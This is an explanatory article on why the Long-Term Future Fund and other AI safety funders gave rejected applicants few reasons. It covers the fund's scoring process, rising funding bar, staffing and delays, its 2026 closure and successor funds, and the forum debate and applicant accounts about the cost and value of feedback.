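# Why AI safety grantmakers rarely explain rejections, and the debate over feedback

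## How the Long-Term Future Fund decided applications and what it told rejected applicants

AI safety is the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm. Much of its early-stage work (a first research project, a change of career, a new organisation) depends on grants from a fairly small set of philanthropic funders, who turn down most applicants. The rejections often give no reason specific to the application. Applicants have complained about this for years and grantmakers have defended it, mostly on the online forum of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money.

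The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was long an obvious place to apply for people without an institution behind them, and anyone could apply without an introduction. It started in 2017 as a programme of EA Funds, a grantmaking body that is now part of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), and its managers announced its closure in the summer of 2026. By EA Funds' count, it made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million. Its remit was humanity's long-term future, including pandemics, but in later years most of the money went to AI risk.

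### From the form to the decision

In *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* (August 2023), Long-Term Future Fund manager Linchuan Zhang described a common kind of applicant as a late undergraduate or recent graduate of a highly selective university, with some record of interest in the field and above-average competence "but nothing exceptional". One version is a junior researcher who asks for a six- to twelve-month stipend to pursue a project that their fairly prominent mentor likes but the fund managers are unexcited about.

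A person could apply to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) for, say, six months of funding for alignment research, which is work on getting AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend. The form took less than an hour, according to EA Funds' *Get funding for your high-impact project*, and applicants could request from $1,000 to $500,000. The average LTFF grant in 2022–23 was about $34,600.

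The fund first rejected applications that were out of scope or clearly too weak. According to an early description of the process, these desk rejections made up about 40 percent of all applications. The share seems to have fallen later. Acceptance rates in the fund's own reports imply that it was about a quarter from January 2022 to April 2023 and 19 percent (153 of 825 applications) over the next eleven months. If so, a growing share of rejections came after someone had considered the application.

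An application that passed the first screening went to one fund manager, who acted as its principal investigator and usually worked part-time alongside another main job. The manager read it closely and often asked the applicant questions or arranged an interview. The manager could also read earlier work, call references and consult outside experts. The manager then wrote a brief summary and gave a score from −5 to +5. Other managers could add their own scores, and the fund approved the grant if the average passed a threshold. By 2023 most applications had only one manager evaluating them, with the chair providing a second check. An application could then go to outside advisers and through a legal review before the fund emailed its decision.

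Scores far from the threshold carried little information, because managers were estimating whether an application would reach it and did not carefully distinguish a −1 from a +1. For a clear rejection, the fund often had only a short summary and a rough number on which to base any feedback.

The fund also raised its funding bar, which stood at 2.0 until November 2022, at 2.5 until July 2023 and at 2.9 that August, because donations had fallen while applications had grown in number and quality. Zhang guessed that the median applicant of the kind described above would land just over the first of those bars and a little under the second. The same proposal from the same person could therefore succeed one autumn and fail the next spring. In the fund's report on its grants from January 2022 onwards, *April 2023*, Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) calculated that the bar adopted at the end of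 2022 would have ruled out 28 percent of the grants made earlier that year. Applicants who fell between the old and new bars were rejected because money had run short, but a bare "no" gave them no way to tell this apart from a judgement on their ability.

The fund's decisions depended partly on its judgement of applicants' ability. It put heavy weight on person-project fit, meaning its view of whether a particular applicant could carry out a particular project well.

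### Volume, staff and waiting times

The fund's workload quadrupled in about two years.

| Period | Applications | Grants | Share funded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 211 | 34 | 16% |
| March 2022 – March 2023 | 878 | 263 | 30% |
| Calendar year 2023 | about 911 | 196 | 22% |
| May 2023 – March 2024 | 825 | 159 | 19% |

The periods overlap, and the shares understate a serious applicant's chances. A fund manager who pulled the 2023 figures from the database in a hurry warned that the total includes people who withdrew (some because another funder had funded them), applications the fund referred elsewhere, and plainly irrelevant ones, such as one from a homeless shelter. Official reports exclude some of these applications by leaving out desk rejections. Bergal and colleagues reported an acceptance rate of 50.0 percent on that basis for January 2022 to April 2023. *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang,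 Parikh and colleagues, 2024) reported 23.7 percent for the following eleven months. With desk rejections included, the rates were 37.4 and 19.3 percent. The 37.4 percent is hard to reconcile with the 30 percent in the table, which covers most of the same period, but the two counts may have treated withdrawn and undecided applications differently. On either count, an applicant's chances fell by more than a third within about a year.

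Staffing did not keep pace. In December 2020 the Long-Term Future Fund had five managers, all volunteers. By 2023 it had more, most working three to ten hours a week, and EA Funds as a whole had one full-time employee, Caleb Parikh. A fund manager replying under Zhang's *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)* put the fund's capacity at about 1.5 full-time equivalents for some 250 grants a year. If a working year is 1,800 hours, that is roughly three hours for each of the 878 applications in the table, funded or not, and those hours also had to cover hiring, fundraising and correspondence.

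The strain on the fund showed in how long applicants waited. Asya Bergal, who became chair in February 2021, pushed for replacing three fixed rounds a year with applications at any time. EA Funds then aimed to decide most applications within 21 days and all of them within 42. From January 2022 to April 2023, the median response took 29 days. Bergal said in 2023 that the mean across the fund's whole history was 54 days, longer than the intended maximum, but cautioned that a few very slow cases could swing that number. In September 2023 the median was still about a month and the mean about two months. A forum user pointed out that the website still promised a reply within eight weeks, and a fund manager apologised. EA Funds at one point reported better figures for all its funds together, with a mean of 25 days and a median of 20 for applications submitted in the previous 90 days. A critic noted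 that such a short window leaves out the applicants who have waited longest. Some people also had trouble getting any answer to their emails.

When Bergal announced in 2023 that she was stepping down, she said fund managers could not reliably meet deadlines because they did the work on top of a main job and had no line manager, and that rolling applications had created more deadlines. She said the collapse in late 2022 of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founders had been major donors, then brought more applications and made each decision harder. She accepted a fair share of the blame. She also thought managers had largely stopped discussing grants with one another and mostly worked through their applications alone. A former fund manager replied that the managers had little time, training or support but a good deal of power.

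### What the fund told people it turned down

In its early years, the fund explained its choice of projects at length. The Long-Term Future Fund (2019) published its reasoning with its April 2019 recommendations, which it reached through independent voting and then discussion. Rejected applicants could also get feedback. A fund manager wrote to the applicants offering public feedback to anyone who asked in the forum thread, and promised private feedback to about seven people for whom it seemed especially valuable. The same manager declined to publish a list of runners-up without first asking them.

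That offer shrank as applications grew. In the description of its process, the fund came to promise feedback only to some applicants, successful or not, whose later work might benefit from it. In a 2021 forum exchange, Bergal mentioned that the fund offered people one-off feedback on their applications. The other person was surprised, having understood the rejection email to mean that the fund could give no further feedback because it received so many applications. Bergal then corrected herself, explaining that requests for feedback had overwhelmed the fund and that it now offered feedback only where a manager was actively interested in giving it.

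So the fund's chair had briefly described a more generous policy than the one in its own emails. The exchange also shows a change since 2019, when applicants could ask for feedback and expect an answer. By 2021, they received feedback only if a manager wanted to give it. The grantmakers cited a lack of time, and have since defended the practice with several other arguments.

*hamp s shortform*, a forum post by the volunteer hamp, describes another rejection email, which EA Funds sent after hamp asked for a small community-building grant. The application was apparently to the EA Infrastructure Fund (EAIF), the LTFF's sister fund for such projects, so the email is weak evidence about the LTFF's own letters. It contained a generic rejection and a link for rating the experience, which would take "just a minute". Hamp wished that EA Funds had spent that minute giving applicants feedback.

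Over the same years, the fund explained its grants less in public. Bergal stopped requiring detailed reports on each batch of grants, because evaluation already took all the managers' time, and the fund moved to a searchable database of grants. She also let grantees opt out of public reporting, and 52 of them, who received $1.41 million in total, did so between January 2022 and April 2023. She had hoped managers would keep writing up grants voluntarily, but they rarely did, and in hindsight she thought this was predictable. She defended both changes by arguing that making more good grants was worth contributing less to public knowledge, but acknowledged that others might weigh this differently. The fund's report on January 2022 to April 2023 again included longer write-ups of some grants.

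Rejected applicants also lost out indirectly when database entries replaced the old reports. The reports covered only funded projects, but a careful reader could see what had persuaded a particular manager and compare that with their own proposal. The database entries give too little detail for much comparison. In 2023 the fund began publishing invented examples of projects near its funding bar, which partly served the same purpose.

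### The closure and the two successors

Individual applicants became an even lower priority before the fund closed. EA Funds paused its grantmaking in June and July 2025. Afterwards, it prioritized registered charities at both the LTFF and the EAIF and asked individuals to allow extra time (EA Funds, 2025, *Evaluation Process Update*).

Parikh, by then head of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), explained its closure in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. Other funders had set up high-volume AI safety programmes since 2017, and the fund's managers felt their other work was more valuable. Parikh also found that many of the most exciting grants, including grants to individuals, created legal or reputational risk for CEA, which had begun to limit the grants the fund would consider. About $2.8 million of the remaining money was to go to existing applications and longtermist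 projects, and about $0.9 million to a new fund at CEA. Parikh told people with live applications that they would hear back whether or not they were funded.

That new fund is the Transformative AI Fund. It is always open and typically makes grants between $10,000 and $150,000, according to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, so the junior researcher with a six-month project would still fit. The large difference from the Long-Term Future Fund is in staffing. Lowe Lundin runs the new fund full-time, and at the launch EA Funds was hiring a full-time programme officer to work with Lundin. EA Funds promised quick and reliable responses, but would not commit to a number of days until it was confident it could meet it. It also promised quarterly reports with sample write-ups of what it funded and why, the first due before the end of 2026. It hopes the reports will open a dialogue "with donors and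 grantees". In the launch announcement, EA Funds did not commit to giving rejected applicants reasons.

Oliver Habryka, a long-serving LTFF manager, launched Lightcone Commons in 2026 as a platform where many donors share one pool of applications, including live LTFF applications whose authors had agreed to sharing. It uses the S-Process, developed for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). Each evaluator ranks projects in the order they would fund them, donors choose which evaluators to follow and how closely, and donors backing the same project split the cost in proportion to their budgets. Habryka expected the first round to distribute $15–25 million. Applications were to close on 23 August 2026, with recommendations due by 23 October. Most applicants learn the outcome only when a round ends, although some donors give chosen individuals a budget for faster grants.

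Lightcone Commons strongly encourages evaluators to explain their rankings but does not require it, and each evaluator decides who can read the explanation. The widest setting opens a document to everyone on the platform "besides applicants". Habryka's launch post has a long section of answers for applicants, but none of them covers reasons for a rejection. SFF's version of the method goes further. A commenter who appeared to speak for SFF said under the same post that it asks its evaluators to give some positive or negative feedback to the organisations they assess.

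Lightcone Commons may also have less feedback to pass on than the LTFF did. At the LTFF, a named manager had rejected the application and could, in principle, have said why. On Lightcone Commons, a screening team reads and rates every application, but evaluators may skip those outside their expertise, and no application is guaranteed a full evaluation. A project can go unfunded because several evaluators studied it and ranked it low, or because none of them evaluated it in full, and the applicant can't tell which.

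## Why grantmakers withhold their reasons

The fullest defence of unexplained rejections is a fund manager's personal post, *Some unfun lessons I learned as a junior grantmaker* (Zhang, 2022). Zhang argued that detailed feedback is rarely worth a grantmaker's time, especially for rejected applicants. Zhang had been evaluating LTFF applications part-time for about four months at that point, and drew most of the lessons from senior grantmakers and abstract reasoning. Bergal and Parikh were among the post's reviewers, so it probably reflects more than one junior manager's opinion. Zhang was sad about the conclusion, having earlier pressed effective altruist organisations to give feedback to people who narrowly missed out on jobs.

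### The price of an hour

Zhang's argument starts from the claim that some grants do far more good than others. Buck Shlegeris, who made grants for the EAIF, thought the top quarter of his grants produced more than half of their total impact. Another grantmaker whom Zhang quoted thought the best tenth of grants did at least ten times as much good per dollar as the worst tenth. Zhang added that evaluators can see much of this difference in advance.

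Evaluators also have little time, and giving feedback leaves them less of it to read other applications, look for promising people who have not applied, advise the strongest grantees, or persuade someone to start a project they want to exist. Quick comments seldom change a plan in the right way. Doing so takes close attention and often several follow-up calls, and even then the result will rarely be one of the fund's best grants. Zhang therefore thought evaluators' time was better spent on other work.

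Written as an inequality, the argument is that a fund should give feedback only if

p × G > h × V

where p is the chance that the feedback improves the applicant's plan, G is the good the improvement would do, h is the number of hours the feedback takes, and V is the good an evaluator could do with one more hour. Zhang thinks p is low, V is high and G is usually small. G is especially small when money is short, because a project that feedback lifts just over the funding bar then displaces another project that was also just over it. That is why it matters whether feedback can produce a top grant.

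Zhang put no numbers on these quantities, but the fund's own figures can be used for a rough estimate. In 2023 the LTFF left about 715 of its 911 applications unfunded. Its capacity of 1.5 full-time equivalents comes to about 2,700 hours a year, or 14 hours for each of that year's 196 grants. A fifteen-minute note takes about a fifty-fifth of that time, so it is worth writing if it has more than a 1.8 percent chance of doing as much good as an average grant. The figures in the last column of the table apply if the evaluator could have done ten times as much good with the time, for instance by finding one of the very best projects.

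| Time per rejection | Hours for 715 rejections | Share of the fund's year | Break-even chance, average hour | Break-even chance, hour worth ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 24 | 1% | 0.2% | 2.4% |
| 15 minutes | 179 | 7% | 1.8% | 18% |
| 2 hours | 1,430 | 53% | 15% | over 100% |

Zhang's conclusion looks right for two hours of feedback, but for two minutes it depends heavily on V. A chance of one in 400 seems easy to reach, and one in 40 less clearly so. The gain need not be a future LTFF grant, since an applicant might drop a weak project sooner or take a better version to another funder.

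*Grantmakers should give more feedback*, by the founder of a Romanian effective altruism group, makes a similar point without the arithmetic. On this view, Zhang's argument covers only feedback that takes a long time to write, so it could not justify what the founder described as the EAIF's policy of giving no feedback by default and a single sentence on request. A commenter fairly complained that the post did not quantify the benefits or costs of feedback, but Zhang had not done so either.

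Feedback can also save evaluators time. Effective altruist funders had rejected Vincent van der Holst's project about four times. He commented on Zhang's post that knowing the reason might have led to a better application or to none at all. Either would have spared the next evaluator some work, possibly more than it would have taken to write the feedback.

The value of an evaluator's hour has also changed. When Zhang wrote in May 2022, effective altruist funders had plenty of money but few people to assess proposals, so an hour of evaluation could lead directly to another grant. By 2023 the LTFF was short of money. More evaluation could then improve the choice of grants but could not add many, so time spent on feedback should have displaced fewer grants. Even so, in August 2023 Zhang ranked eight things above general feedback, including finding a new chair, deciding faster, having more people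 look at each application, and raising money. Feedback for the most promising applicants and grantees was also among the eight, so the low priority applied to feedback for everyone else. Zhang would have liked to give more feedback if the fund had about three times as much capacity to evaluate applications.

The Future Fund, the FTX Foundation's grantmaking programme, defended the same practice on a larger scale. It rejected more than 1,600 of the roughly 1,700 applications to its first open call, nearly all without feedback. Nick Beckstead (2022) answered complaints in the comments on his post *Some clarifications on the Future Fund's approach to grantmaking*, saying that feedback for everyone who wanted it would take too much time from other work. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, called constructive feedback on thousands of applications impossible, while Beckstead said only that it would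 be hard and would need an innovative approach.

Ferenc Huszár, a machine-learning researcher, doubted that a fund with nothing useful to say about thousands of applications could evaluate them within two weeks and allocate at least $100 million a year on that basis. Both could be true if deciding yes or no takes less thought than giving useful advice. But Huszár was asking for very little, and thought it would help even to learn whether anyone had spent more than a minute on the application.

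Robert Wiblin, of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, replied that proper feedback might cut applicants' chances of funding by 30 or 50 percent, because evaluators would get through fewer proposals. He would rather have a 20 percent chance without feedback than a 10 percent chance with it. On the LTFF's figures, feedback would have to take roughly two hours per rejection to halve applicants' chances, and a fifteen-minute note would reduce them by about 7 percent. A forum user called Khorton, who regularly gave feedback to more than 80 people, objected that few people had requested the kind of feedback Wiblin was describing. Wiblin then agreed that picking the main reason from a list was probably fine.

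Huszár also suggested hiring someone to follow the decisions and write the feedback. Beckstead answered that early hires shape an organisation's culture and that existing staff would have to supervise the work closely. Wiblin added that anyone able to write helpful feedback could evaluate more proposals instead. In a forum exchange, someone answering for EA Funds said that it had discussed a similar idea, a secretariat to collect managers' views and write to applicants, but that time was a bigger constraint than pay.

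Under Zhang's post, a commenter asked why the fund's managers were part-time if their work was so valuable. Parikh gave an answer four years later in the Long-Term Future Fund's closure announcement. Parikh argued that full-time grantmakers have too little contact with research and with building organisations to form deep views of their own, so the fund relied on people who mostly did that work. Parikh also said that small grants benefit greatly from dedicated staff. The argument for part-timers is about judgement, so it doesn't rule out having a full-time colleague write the letters.

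### Reasons that are hard to put in a letter

Sometimes an evaluator has time to explain a rejection but can't do so both kindly and accurately. Zhang reported that the LTFF rejected most of the in-scope projects it seriously considered because of poor person-project fit. This meant that the manager doubted the applicant's general competence or suitability for the project, or had vetted them poorly. Someone who submits a badly scoped research proposal might make an excellent operations manager, but the fund had no good way to find that out, and its managers were not career advisers. In an honest rejection letter, the manager would have to judge the applicant on little evidence.

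It is not clear how common such cases were. In another answer, given in a forum question session, the fund ranked the reasons in the opposite order, attributing most rejections to doubts that the project would be valuable enough even if carried out well, and a minority to doubts about execution. This left aside applications that were obviously a poor fit. Both accounts are impressions, but if the second is closer to the truth, most letters could have discussed the proposal without mentioning the applicant's abilities.

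*Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* (Zhang, 2023) gives later, anonymised examples of the fund's rejections, some easier to explain than others. One academic proposed a supposedly new line of research that a scientist in an adjacent field recognised as a common one. Other applicants had already received a grant and produced mediocre results or none. A manager could have explained any of these decisions in a sentence or two. Zhang also followed up rumours about another applicant and found serious problems of integrity. Even a short explanation of that rejection might have exposed the people who had spoken up.

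The same post gives several reasons for not publishing explanations. The fund may hold private information, a public write-up can look like an attack on someone weaker, and other funders may copy a subjective verdict. These are much better arguments against publishing explanations than against emailing them privately to applicants. In the comments, Zhang said it would be fine 97 percent of the time to share the fund's thoughts with the applicant and everyone else. If so, confidentiality accounts for few of the unexplained rejections.

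An adviser to EA Funds, who also worked on CEA's community health team, said that a rejection can be hard to explain when it rests on several small doubts, none of them decisive alone. If the evaluator mentions only one, the applicant may think that fixing it would have changed the decision. If the evaluator mentions them all, the applicant gets a long list of criticisms in which the evaluator has little confidence.

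A commenter who had worked on very large government grant programmes was unconvinced, arguing that grantmakers should already be recording their judgements and what changed them, because otherwise they can't learn from their mistakes. The commenter added that a good record should be easy to turn into feedback. The adviser replied that the written notes are often unfit to share and would need significant work. The commenter saw this as the fundamental problem.

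Both descriptions fit the LTFF's brief notes on clear rejections. The reply explains why feedback would have taken a lot of time, but it also concedes that the fund was making decisions it could not easily reconstruct. Whether better records would have been worth the effort again depends on how valuable the grantmakers' time was.

An organiser who has evaluated applicants for AI Safety Camp, a research programme, thinks the difficulty of explaining a rejection depends on how the selection works. When applicants are judged against a fixed standard, the evaluator has to work out why someone failed to finish evaluating them, so giving feedback takes little extra work. When many people compete for a few places, most of those rejected did not stand out, and the rest may have put the evaluator off in some way that is hard to explain. The LTFF, with its shifting funding bar, fell between the two.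 Under Lightcone Commons' ranking system, "others ranked higher" is a more complete explanation than it would have been at the LTFF.

Grantmakers may also withhold their reasons out of kindness. A commenter under *Grantmakers should give more feedback* who had read grant applications said that most were closer to making no sense than to being one improvement short of excellent, which suggests that honest feedback would often be harsh. Another commenter suspected that grantmakers feared giving false hope, since an applicant who fixed the one fault they mentioned would still have several others. A third thought that shielding applicants from a bad score was paternalistic. False hope is a more serious worry than harshness, but a grantmaker can reduce it by saying plainly that a new version is unlikely to succeed.

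### Whether applicants would read too much into a comment

Over-updating means changing plans more than a brief comment justifies because the comment came from a funder. Zhang thought this could easily do harm. An applicant who hopes to reapply has a strong incentive to follow a funder's passing remark, even if the evaluator spent only an hour on a subject the applicant has studied for years.

The adviser to EA Funds had seen feedback push projects in directions that were not especially good, sometimes because the two sides disagreed about what a reasonable response would be. The former government grantmaker said there was no evidence for this concern, and asked why it should count against giving feedback to people who were not getting the money anyway. Without reasons, these applicants might change their plans at random or abandon a project that had nearly succeeded. The adviser conceded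 that neither of them had shown how often applicants cause problems by changing too much in response to feedback, and wondered whether a few cases had prompted an overreaction. The adviser still thought feedback was most useful after a near miss, when the evaluator could name a change that would probably lead to approval.

People can also over-interpret a bare rejection. A former employee of TripleByte, a company that interviewed software engineers and gave every candidate feedback, pointed out that rejected people come up with their own theories about why. The funder never sees these theories, so it cannot correct them. By that standard, feedback only has to be better than the applicant's guess.

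An applicant should give one evaluator's reasons more weight if other evaluators would share them. The philosopher Michael Plant asked about such agreement in a comment on Zhang's 2022 post. He suggested that if grantmakers largely agree about which projects are best, less busy people could make the same choices and have time to give feedback. Zhang replied that LTFF managers agreed about top grants much more often than they disagreed, and usually agreed about other grants too. Zhang thought this was partly because they were right and partly because the fund had selected people who reasoned alike. Another commenter proposed a test in which several grantmakers would independently assess a random sample of the strongest applications.

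Zhang cited no measurement of how much managers agreed, and by 2023 the fund's routine work could hardly have produced one, because most applications had a single evaluator. If managers agreed because they thought alike, one manager's reasons would be a good guide to reapplying to the LTFF but a poorer guide to the project's quality. The separate rankings in the S-Process might provide better evidence.

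Nonprofit AF's *Should funders give feedback to grant applicants who get rejected?* describes scores as mostly subjective and much of the outcome as luck. Its author, who has taken part in many grantmaking processes in the wider nonprofit sector, dislikes feedback because it helps people adapt to a bad system. This is one person's opinion and does not concern AI safety funders. If it were true of them, applicants would have equally good reason to discount specific comments and the rejection itself.

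### Anger, reputation and the law

Shlegeris said the trouble with giving short reasons was that they might make an applicant really angry. He disagreed with those who thought the reasons would take a lot of work to write, but said that avoiding anger meant choosing words carefully and showing drafts to other people. An applicant who felt insulted might complain about the evaluator for the next five years. If he is right, a two-minute note can easily become a fifteen-minute one, and the estimate in the first row of the table is optimistic.

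Wiblin guessed that about one recipient in a hundred would get angry and cause trouble, which would mean about seven people a year at the LTFF and sixteen after the Future Fund's open call. Beckstead worried about rarer and more damaging cases, in which a stranger posts a badly worded sentence from a letter on Twitter or threatens to sue. Even if the chance were only one in a thousand per letter, sending 1,600 letters would carry about an 80 percent chance of at least one incident. But the benefits of feedback also grow with the number of letters, so the higher overall risk matters only if a single incident could seriously damage the fund.

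Withholding feedback also angers people. Van der Holst wrote that applicants sometimes take it as an insult, and complaints on the forum support this. TripleByte's experience also counts against the more alarming predictions. According to the former employee, the company's fears of lawsuits and bad publicity proved greatly exaggerated, even though it emailed candidates on a massive scale and never had a lawyer check the emails. TripleByte dealt with job candidates rather than grant applicants, and a small community may hold grudges for longer, but the grantmakers' predictions lack even this much evidence from practice.

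In 2023 Zhang, an LTFF manager, recalled drafting fairly elaborate feedback for an applicant some months earlier and being dissuaded from sending it, "in retrospect for probably the right reasons". Zhang did not say what those reasons were, but the draft was already written, so the objection was presumably to its content or the likely reaction rather than to the time involved.

EA Funds appears never to have officially given legal risk as a reason for withholding feedback. An older version of its application page mentions neither feedback nor legal risk, and Zhang's two posts do not use the argument. It comes from Beckstead, who mentioned lawsuit threats, and from discussions of hiring. In one of those discussions, a commenter said that nobody had produced much evidence of considerable legal risk. A lawyer in the effective altruism community replied that people in the United States sue over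 all sorts of things, but that there was minimal risk in giving honest feedback with ordinary sensitivity to people who seem well-intentioned. This was an informal opinion about job applicants, and no lawyer seems to have said the same about grants.

The legal risk mentioned in the Long-Term Future Fund's closure announcement is a separate matter, since it concerned which grants EA Funds could make. In a dispute over an EAIF application, recorded in the comments on *Lies and disrespect from the EA Infrastructure Fund*, Parikh said that grants for mental health support were complicated because the fund had to show a pure public benefit. Parikh had already told the applicant by email that the grant was legally challenging, so the fund was able to disclose the legal obstacle.

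## What applicants lose when a rejection comes without reasons

A funder may reject an application because it is out of scope, the project looks weak, the evaluator doubts the applicant can carry it out, or the project is good but the money has run out. The applicant's best response depends on the reason: apply elsewhere, revise the plan, get more training, or wait. Without an explanation, the applicant can't tell which reason applies. A commenter in the debate over feedback described rejected applicants as exploring "a very dark space", unable to tell when to give up, how much to invest in a fallback, or whether to adjust a proposal slightly or start again.

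### How much a bare rejection tells an applicant

Some invented numbers show the size of the problem. Suppose an applicant gives even odds to being near the funding bar, with a 40 percent chance of a grant, or far below it, with a 2 percent chance. The funder rejects 60 percent of applicants near the bar and 98 percent of those far below it. After one rejection, Bayes' rule gives

P(near | rejected) = (0.5 × 0.60) / (0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.98) = 0.38

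Suppose the funder tells 25 percent of rejected applicants near the bar, and 1 percent of the others, that they were in the top tenth of rejections.

| What the applicant knows | Chance of being near the bar | Chance of a grant next time |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 21% |
| One rejection | 38% | 16% |
| Two independent rejections | 27% | 12% |
| One rejection with a "top tenth" note | 94% | 38% |
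| One rejection without a note, from a funder that sends them | 32% | 14% |

A one-sentence note changes the applicant's estimate much more than a second rejection, which may take months to arrive. A second rejection also counts for less than the table suggests if it comes from the same evaluator or from a funder who has heard about the first. But the three-quarters of rejected applicants near the bar who don't get a note become slightly more pessimistic than they should be.

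What an applicant should conclude from a rejection also depends on how much money the funder has. If a shortage cuts the chance of funding for an applicant near the bar from 40 to 10 percent, a rejection should lower the applicant's estimate of being near the bar only from 50 to 48 percent, because the funder now rejects nearly everyone. An applicant who doesn't know about the shortage will think too badly of the project, or of themselves. This could easily have happened in 2023, when alignment grantmakers went from having money to spare to running short within a month or two, according to *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now*. The post based this mostly on word of mouth, which a newcomer without contacts might not have heard.

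Applicants may also badly misjudge their odds before they apply. When a fund manager posted the LTFF's 2023 figures, someone considering applying commented that they would have guessed a success rate ten times lower. Another commenter thought that people without experience of the grant system usually expect funding to be much easier to get than it is.

### What applicants report

Few junior alignment researchers have written publicly about being turned down by the LTFF. The accounts from 2025 and 2026 are mostly about rejections from fellowships, which are training or research programmes. The angriest complaints about grants are mostly about the EAIF.

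The founder of EA Romania, who wrote the main forum post calling for more feedback, had applied to the EA Infrastructure Fund. He went to its office hours at a London conference in 2022 to ask about his application, and met many people who also complained about the lack of feedback. Several people he spoke to had been rejected repeatedly, by funders or by careers advisers, and felt frustrated and somewhat disrespected. He worried most about founders of national groups, whose experience can affect a whole local movement. He acknowledged that the people he spoke to might not be representative.

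Van der Holst estimated that he had spent 50 hours writing his four or so rejected proposals to funds he did not name. He said he understood why they gave no feedback and was not insulted, but found a "no" harder to accept than a "no, because". A fellowship application can take nearly as long as one of those proposals. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025), one applicant logged nine hours, including interviews, for a single online research programme.

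At 12 hours per proposal, an applicant near the bar in the example above would spend about 30 hours for each grant won, and one far below it about 600. But someone answering for EA Funds doubted that people apply for grants too often, and this seems partly right. A 2 percent chance of the LTFF's average grant of $34,600 is worth about $690, a decent return on 12 hours' work, although the winner still has to carry out the project. Applicants can lose much more by spending years on the wrong preparation or by leaving a field in which they might have done well, so wasted hours are probably not the main loss.

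One early LTFF case shows how hard it is to learn from a rejection. An aspiring alignment researcher in southern Japan had received nine months of funding from the researcher Paul Christiano, then applied to the LTFF and another fund. Both rejected the application. In *I'm leaving AI alignment* (2020), the applicant announced that they were leaving the field after four years of trying. They blamed their own weak results and a lack of relationships with people who could have vouched for them, and did not complain about either fund. Two weeks later they added that their biggest mistake had been to pursue results before learning the basics of machine learning. By December, AI Safety Camp had chosen their research proposal for one of its teams, and they thought that doing projects might have been fine after all, provided they had kept to one area. The post mentions no reasons from either fund,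 so these explanations were the applicant's own. A manager who had read the application could perhaps have told them which explanation was closest to the truth.

In *I am unable to get any AI safety related fellowships or*, a junior applicant reported being rejected from every fellowship and summer research position they had tried. They could not tell whether they lacked the experience to get started or were going about it the wrong way. Someone who advises major technology organisations on AI safety replied that they too had failed to get any advertised fellowship or scholarship in at least five years of applying. The reply was reassuring about what a rejection means, but it didn't help the applicant work out what to change.

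Generic advice doesn't solve the problem either. *How to Properly Reject AI Safety Fellowship Applicants* (2026), written by a rejected applicant who had collected letters from more than 20 organisations, divides rejected applicants into near misses, people who need more training, long shots, and people who applied to the wrong kind of programme. Almost half the letters recommended BlueDot, which runs introductory courses. Someone who has already taken the courses learns nothing from this and may feel stuck at the start. Polite wording can also mislead. The same person runs a fellowship in Lisbon and published its letters in *AI Fellowship Rejection Letter Templates and Lessons*. The letter for applicants who were not near misses mentions "many more strong applicants than places" and says the decision is not a judgement on their potential. A long shot could reasonably conclude that they had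 only just missed out.

Some applicants begin to distrust the evaluator. After several unexplained rejections, one EAIF applicant wrote to a fund manager that a single line of feedback would help, and admitted feeling, perhaps irrationally, that the manager disliked them. The applicant says the manager then sent feedback that contained factual errors about their organisation. If this account is accurate, the applicant could not have found or corrected those errors without being given the reasons.

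A therapist who had worked with effective altruists and rationalists for more than two years described how rejection affected them, mostly in job applications, though the therapist thought the same applied to grants. In the therapist's account, rejection hurts more when it comes from people the applicant admires and when there are few places to apply. Without feedback, some clients became confused and despairing, and some people burned out or left the movement because they felt inadequate. People who seek therapy are probably hit harder by rejection than most applicants, so the account can't show how common these reactions are. It also doesn't separate the pain of being rejected from the pain of not knowing why.

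### Late and missing replies

Many complaints about funders are really about delay. A prompt rejection without reasons at least lets the applicant move on, while someone still waiting can't safely take another job or give up the project. Funders need to explain delays too, as LTFF applicants found in 2023.

That summer the fund reported publicly that it had put on hold roughly the bottom 40 percent of the grants above its funding bar, because it did not know how much money it would have. A forum user asked whether the fund had told the applicants. The user had just spoken to one who knew nothing about the hold and suspected that their own application was affected. Another person had applied at the end of April, emailed twice over four months and received no reply. A fund manager apologised and said that an email explaining the situation should just have arrived. These applicants had not been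 rejected, and some of them did not know that the fund wanted to support their proposals.

JJ Hepburn ran AI Safety Support, which offered newcomers to the field advice, coaching and help with administering grants. It ran out of money while waiting for an LTFF decision. In the comments on *Shutting Down AI Safety Support*, Hepburn recalled talking to someone who could have funded a year of its work. The potential donor hesitated mainly because the LTFF had still not decided, which they took to mean that the fund had concerns. Hepburn learned only after announcing the closure that the fund was short of money, and reasoned that it would already have rejected the proposal if it fell below the normal bar. Knowing this earlier might have helped Hepburn persuade the donor, but it might not have saved the organisation for long, because Hepburn was also burnt out and did not want to go through another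 application.

Hepburn asked mainly for better communication, which would have helped even if the decision had taken as long. In *Uncommon Career Advice*, Hepburn argued that a decision expected in 90 days and delivered in 85 is better than one expected in 30 and delivered in 35. After the closure, several people privately told Hepburn about their bad experiences. Some had won funding more than once but did not reapply because of how the process had gone, and at least one had drafted a post about it but did not feel comfortable publishing it. If this is common, public complaints understate the problem. But Hepburn had just become known for criticising the LTFF, and would naturally have heard from people who agreed.

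In a dispute over an EAIF grant for mental health support, the applicant faced both delay and confusion about what the fund had decided. In October 2023 a psychotherapist asked for money to treat effective altruists free of charge and gave a hard deadline of 24 November, which the fund missed. At the end of January, Parikh wrote that the fund was interested in a grant on somewhat different terms, subject to legal review. The therapist took this as a yes and stopped accepting new clients. By March the fund had still not made a final decision, and the therapist, who had sent 35 emails to three managers, published a complaint.

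Parikh apologised for the communication but disputed some details. He said he had given target dates rather than promises, had not known that the therapist had stopped taking clients, and had rejected the original proposal in January before suggesting another version. Tom Barnes, the manager who had first evaluated the application, also apologised and estimated that for three months the EAIF had been staffed by the equivalent of at most a quarter of a full-time worker. Commenters pointed out that an expression of interest is not a commitment. Even so, saying plainly in January that the original proposal had failed, and why, might have prevented the worst of the misunderstanding.

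### What other people infer

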